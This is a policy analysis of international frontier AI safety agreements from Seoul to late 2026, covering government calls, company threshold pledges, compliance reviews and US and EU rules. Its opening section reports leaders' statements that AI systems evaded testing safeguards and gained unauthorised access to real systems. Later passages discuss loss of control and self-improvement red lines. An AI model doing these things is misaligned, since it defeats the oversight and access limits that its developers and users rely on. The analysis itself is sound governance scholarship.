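On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a new appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there were 21 countries a day later. The launch list included nine of the 27 countries behind the Ministerial Statement, but not the United States, France, China or either of the Seoul hosts.

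The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. At Seoul, ministers had described circumventing safeguards as something a model might do. In response to the recent incidents, the leaders called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

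That last proposal offers an answer to the question left open at the Paris panel, since governments would at least meet when a model crossed a threshold. It also uses capability thresholds, which evaluators can test more directly than risk. But the leaders did not say what the thresholds would be or who would set them, and they asked countries only to "explore" creating the institution. The institution could not convene governments until someone had finished the work on thresholds that ministers planned in 2024.

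France then gathered a smaller group for the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

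The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially misuse and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. These commitments are firmer than "plan to collaborate", and comparable results would make shared thresholds easier to set. But the text contains no thresholds, common risk limits or deadline, and it leaves safety standards to national authorities. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, even during training, but no government or company specified what should trigger a shutdown. The French group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

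The signatories credited several earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, including the company commitments from Seoul and the Finnish-Norwegian appeal. They did not mention the ministers' threshold plan or the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. If governments had agreed on thresholds there, a declaration on the same subject nine months later would probably have built on them.

Britain made the latest proposal on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

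- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these is a threshold in the Seoul sense, though Burnham described a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. That resembles one of the red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024, that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. To make the tipping point a working threshold, governments would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, since AI can take over research gradually. The British institute is due to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

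## How the government texts and the company commitments fitted together

The lack of proposals on thresholds also left a gap in the companies' pledges. On the summit's first day, sixteen AI companies had promised to set their own thresholds and align them with relevant international agreements that their home governments had joined. By the companies' deadline in February 2025, governments had not agreed on any thresholds for the companies to align theirs with.

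### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text. The central promises were to:

- assess the risks of frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable"
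- publish a safety framework before the French summit
- not develop or deploy a model "at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds

A company could base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, provided it was possible to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. It also had to explain how it chose its thresholds and give examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable.

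This is firmer language than the ministers used for their own plan. The companies used the word "commit" for the stop rule and treated the French summit as a deadline rather than an ambition. But they allowed their approaches to "evolve in the future", as long as they published the changes and their reasons.

The first sixteen signatories came from four regions:

- **North America:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Cohere from Canada
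- **Asia:** Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China
- **Middle East:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from the United Arab Emirates
- **Europe:** Mistral AI from France

Four more companies joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, names the newcomers as Nvidia, the American coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The law firm Freshfields had thought the presence of both American and Chinese companies particularly significant, given how differently the two countries regulate technology (*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*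 (2024)).

### Where the texts touch

In the Declaration, leaders only noted the companies' pledges, in a sentence about the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers. Neither the Statement of Intent nor the Ministerial Statement mentions the pledges, as the full texts published by the Australian Government show. Ministers did describe a role for governments alongside the companies. Governments would establish frameworks for managing risk in their own jurisdictions, promote "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks, and help to identify thresholds.

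The company commitments gave governments four possible roles. Companies would consider test results from their home governments, take those governments' input on thresholds, and share with them details too sensitive to publish, in each case "as appropriate." They would also explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders helped to assess their risks. A company could meet the literal terms of these commitments without ever consulting its government, provided it consulted someone else it trusted and was open about it.

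The clause on international agreements has no such qualifier. Thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". This was the most direct way for a threshold set by governments to apply to the companies, but existing agreements contained almost nothing for thresholds to align with. Ministers cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and a UN Security Council resolution, but none of these specifies how much help an AI model may give. Even if ministers had agreed on thresholds, a company lawyer could have argued that the clause did not cover them, because governments are "party" to treaties, not to political statements.

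The clause would have had a wide reach. The companies defined a home government as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. By that definition, the home governments of fifteen of the first sixteen companies signed the Ministerial Statement. The exception was Zhipu.ai, whose home country, China, did not sign.

It would have made more sense, though, for governments to finish their proposals before companies set their thresholds. Both were due before the French summit, so even if they had been on time, companies would have written their frameworks before they knew what governments wanted, and would have had to revise them afterwards.

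The ministers planned to identify thresholds together with the private sector, and they did not write that any company would have to adopt them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore seems to read too much into the plan when it describes a "regulatory appetite to challenge" the limits that companies had set for themselves, though some officials may well have had that appetite.

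### "Severe" and "intolerable"

Governments and companies used similar words for different tests. The ministers' test was whether a model's risk would be "severe" without safeguards, which would make safeguards necessary. The companies' test was about "residual risks", the risks that remain once safeguards are in place. Each company committed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep these risks below its threshold.

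The same two tests apply to a circular saw. It is dangerous enough to need a guard, but the manufacturer has to withdraw it only if no guard makes it acceptably safe.

The companies' text is slightly unclear on this. It defines a threshold in terms of the risk a model would pose "unless adequately mitigated", which sounds like the ministers' test, but its stop rule compares the threshold with the risk that remains after mitigation. Most published frameworks deal with the problem by using capability thresholds to trigger safeguards and providing for a halt if the safeguards fall short.

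Governments claimed a share in deciding when safeguards become necessary, but left companies to decide how much risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place. The second decision is harder and more obviously a matter for the public.

### A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon

Suppose evaluators find that a new model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Ministers had named this danger at Seoul and planned next to work out, with companies and researchers, how much help counts as meaningful. Governments could also promote outside tests of the model. The developer would run its own tests, compare the results with its threshold, add safeguards, judge the remaining risk and decide whether to release the model.

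Governments never did their part, so each company defined meaningful help for itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the definitions in force in December 2025, including these:

| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and use it |
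| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with using the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft ("high" level) | Someone of medium skill, for example with a science education | Develop and deliver a known weapon |
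| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |

All five describe roughly the same risk, but they could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Google DeepMind classes attackers by their resources, while the others class them by skill or training. Microsoft has a higher, "critical" level for models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person, so its rating of a model depends on how little skill the person being helped has.

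Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows what companies decided on their own. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stronger protections. As a precaution, it tightened security against theft of the model and made the safeguards harder to get around, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A threshold for safeguards ought to work this way, but Anthropic had set the threshold itself and also decided that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

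If two companies had tested similar models and only one had placed its model above its own threshold, no government standard would have shown which company was right. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early online commentary, pointed out that the pledges did not settle where the thresholds lie or whether the mitigations are sufficient, though it conceded that these are hard to write commitments about.

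### How many companies complied

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first assessment right after the deadline of 10 February 2025, checking the sixteen original signatories against each part of their pledge. It found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

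The Midas Project also graded the companies on quality, and even the compliant ones did poorly. Anthropic got the top grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. In its press release, published by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group criticized vague thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR checked only whether each company had published a framework. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Zhang and colleagues count all eight as having broken the promise, and note that these include every Chinese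 signatory. A more lenient reader could accept the IBM and Samsung documents and count six.

Much of the improvement from six out of sixteen to twelve out of twenty comes from the easier test and the new members. Of the original sixteen, ten had frameworks by December 2025. The Midas Project had already found ten at least partly compliant in February, so few of the companies that were behind seem to have caught up.

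Some companies published a framework without adopting the stop rule. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

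In February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the best grade, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to Zhang and colleagues. It cited collective action problems, which roughly means that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

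The change is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot contain. But Anthropic could cite the sentence about evolving approaches, since it had published its reasons. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

By July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). They did so as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The institute still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

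### What legislators took up

On this record, governments appear to have left companies to set their own limits, which many did badly or not at all. Defenders of the pledges measure success differently, arguing that companies needed to try out safety frameworks before governments could sensibly require them.

Some supporters took this view from the start. The UK government announced the pledges in a press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, in which Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report, welcomed the pledges but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to follow.

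Regulation did follow, and it uses the same kind of document:

| Instrument | Status | What developers must do | Who sets the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Write a framework before putting a model on the market, with measurable tiers of risk | Developers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that describes thresholds for catastrophic risk | Developers |
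| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework that describes tests and safeguards in detail | Developers |

The resemblance to Seoul is close. A December 2024 draft of the EU code, which Raman and colleagues quote, even had a version of the stop rule. Providers would set out when they would not proceed because mitigations could not keep risk below "an unacceptable level".

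Influence is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues write that company frameworks "have informed binding regulation" in all three places, but their evidence is the content of the rules, not drafting records or statements from legislators. METR prints clauses from the EU code and SB 53 beside the matching passages in company frameworks, which also shows similarity rather than influence. Still, legislators are unlikely to have arrived independently at the idea of a document that each company writes for itself around thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

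Even so, they could have taken the idea from the companies without the summit. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The summit probably helped spread the practice. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and by December 2025 there were twelve. The clearest documented link to the Seoul pledges is that signatories credited them in the Paris Call, which is also voluntary.

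The new rules fix some of the pledges' weaknesses. A large developer in California must now follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million, and New York's law allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. All three instruments also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, which the companies had not promised at Seoul. But none of them sets the level of risk that is too high. Developers still choose their own thresholds, and if a developer removes a promise from its framework, the duty to follow the framework no longer covers that promise. The defenders are right that the pledges gave governments something to build on, but governments have not set the thresholds themselves, which is what critics most wanted.

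### More pledges

The US federal government has continued to rely on voluntary promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House text on 29 September 2026. All six had already signed the Seoul commitments. The text's four points, known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, cover internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

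The provisions on audits and boards are more specific than anything in the Seoul pledges, in which companies agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". But Duball describes no thresholds or stop rule, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

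In early December, Microsoft and several of the same companies agreed to ten further principles for responsible development. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland.
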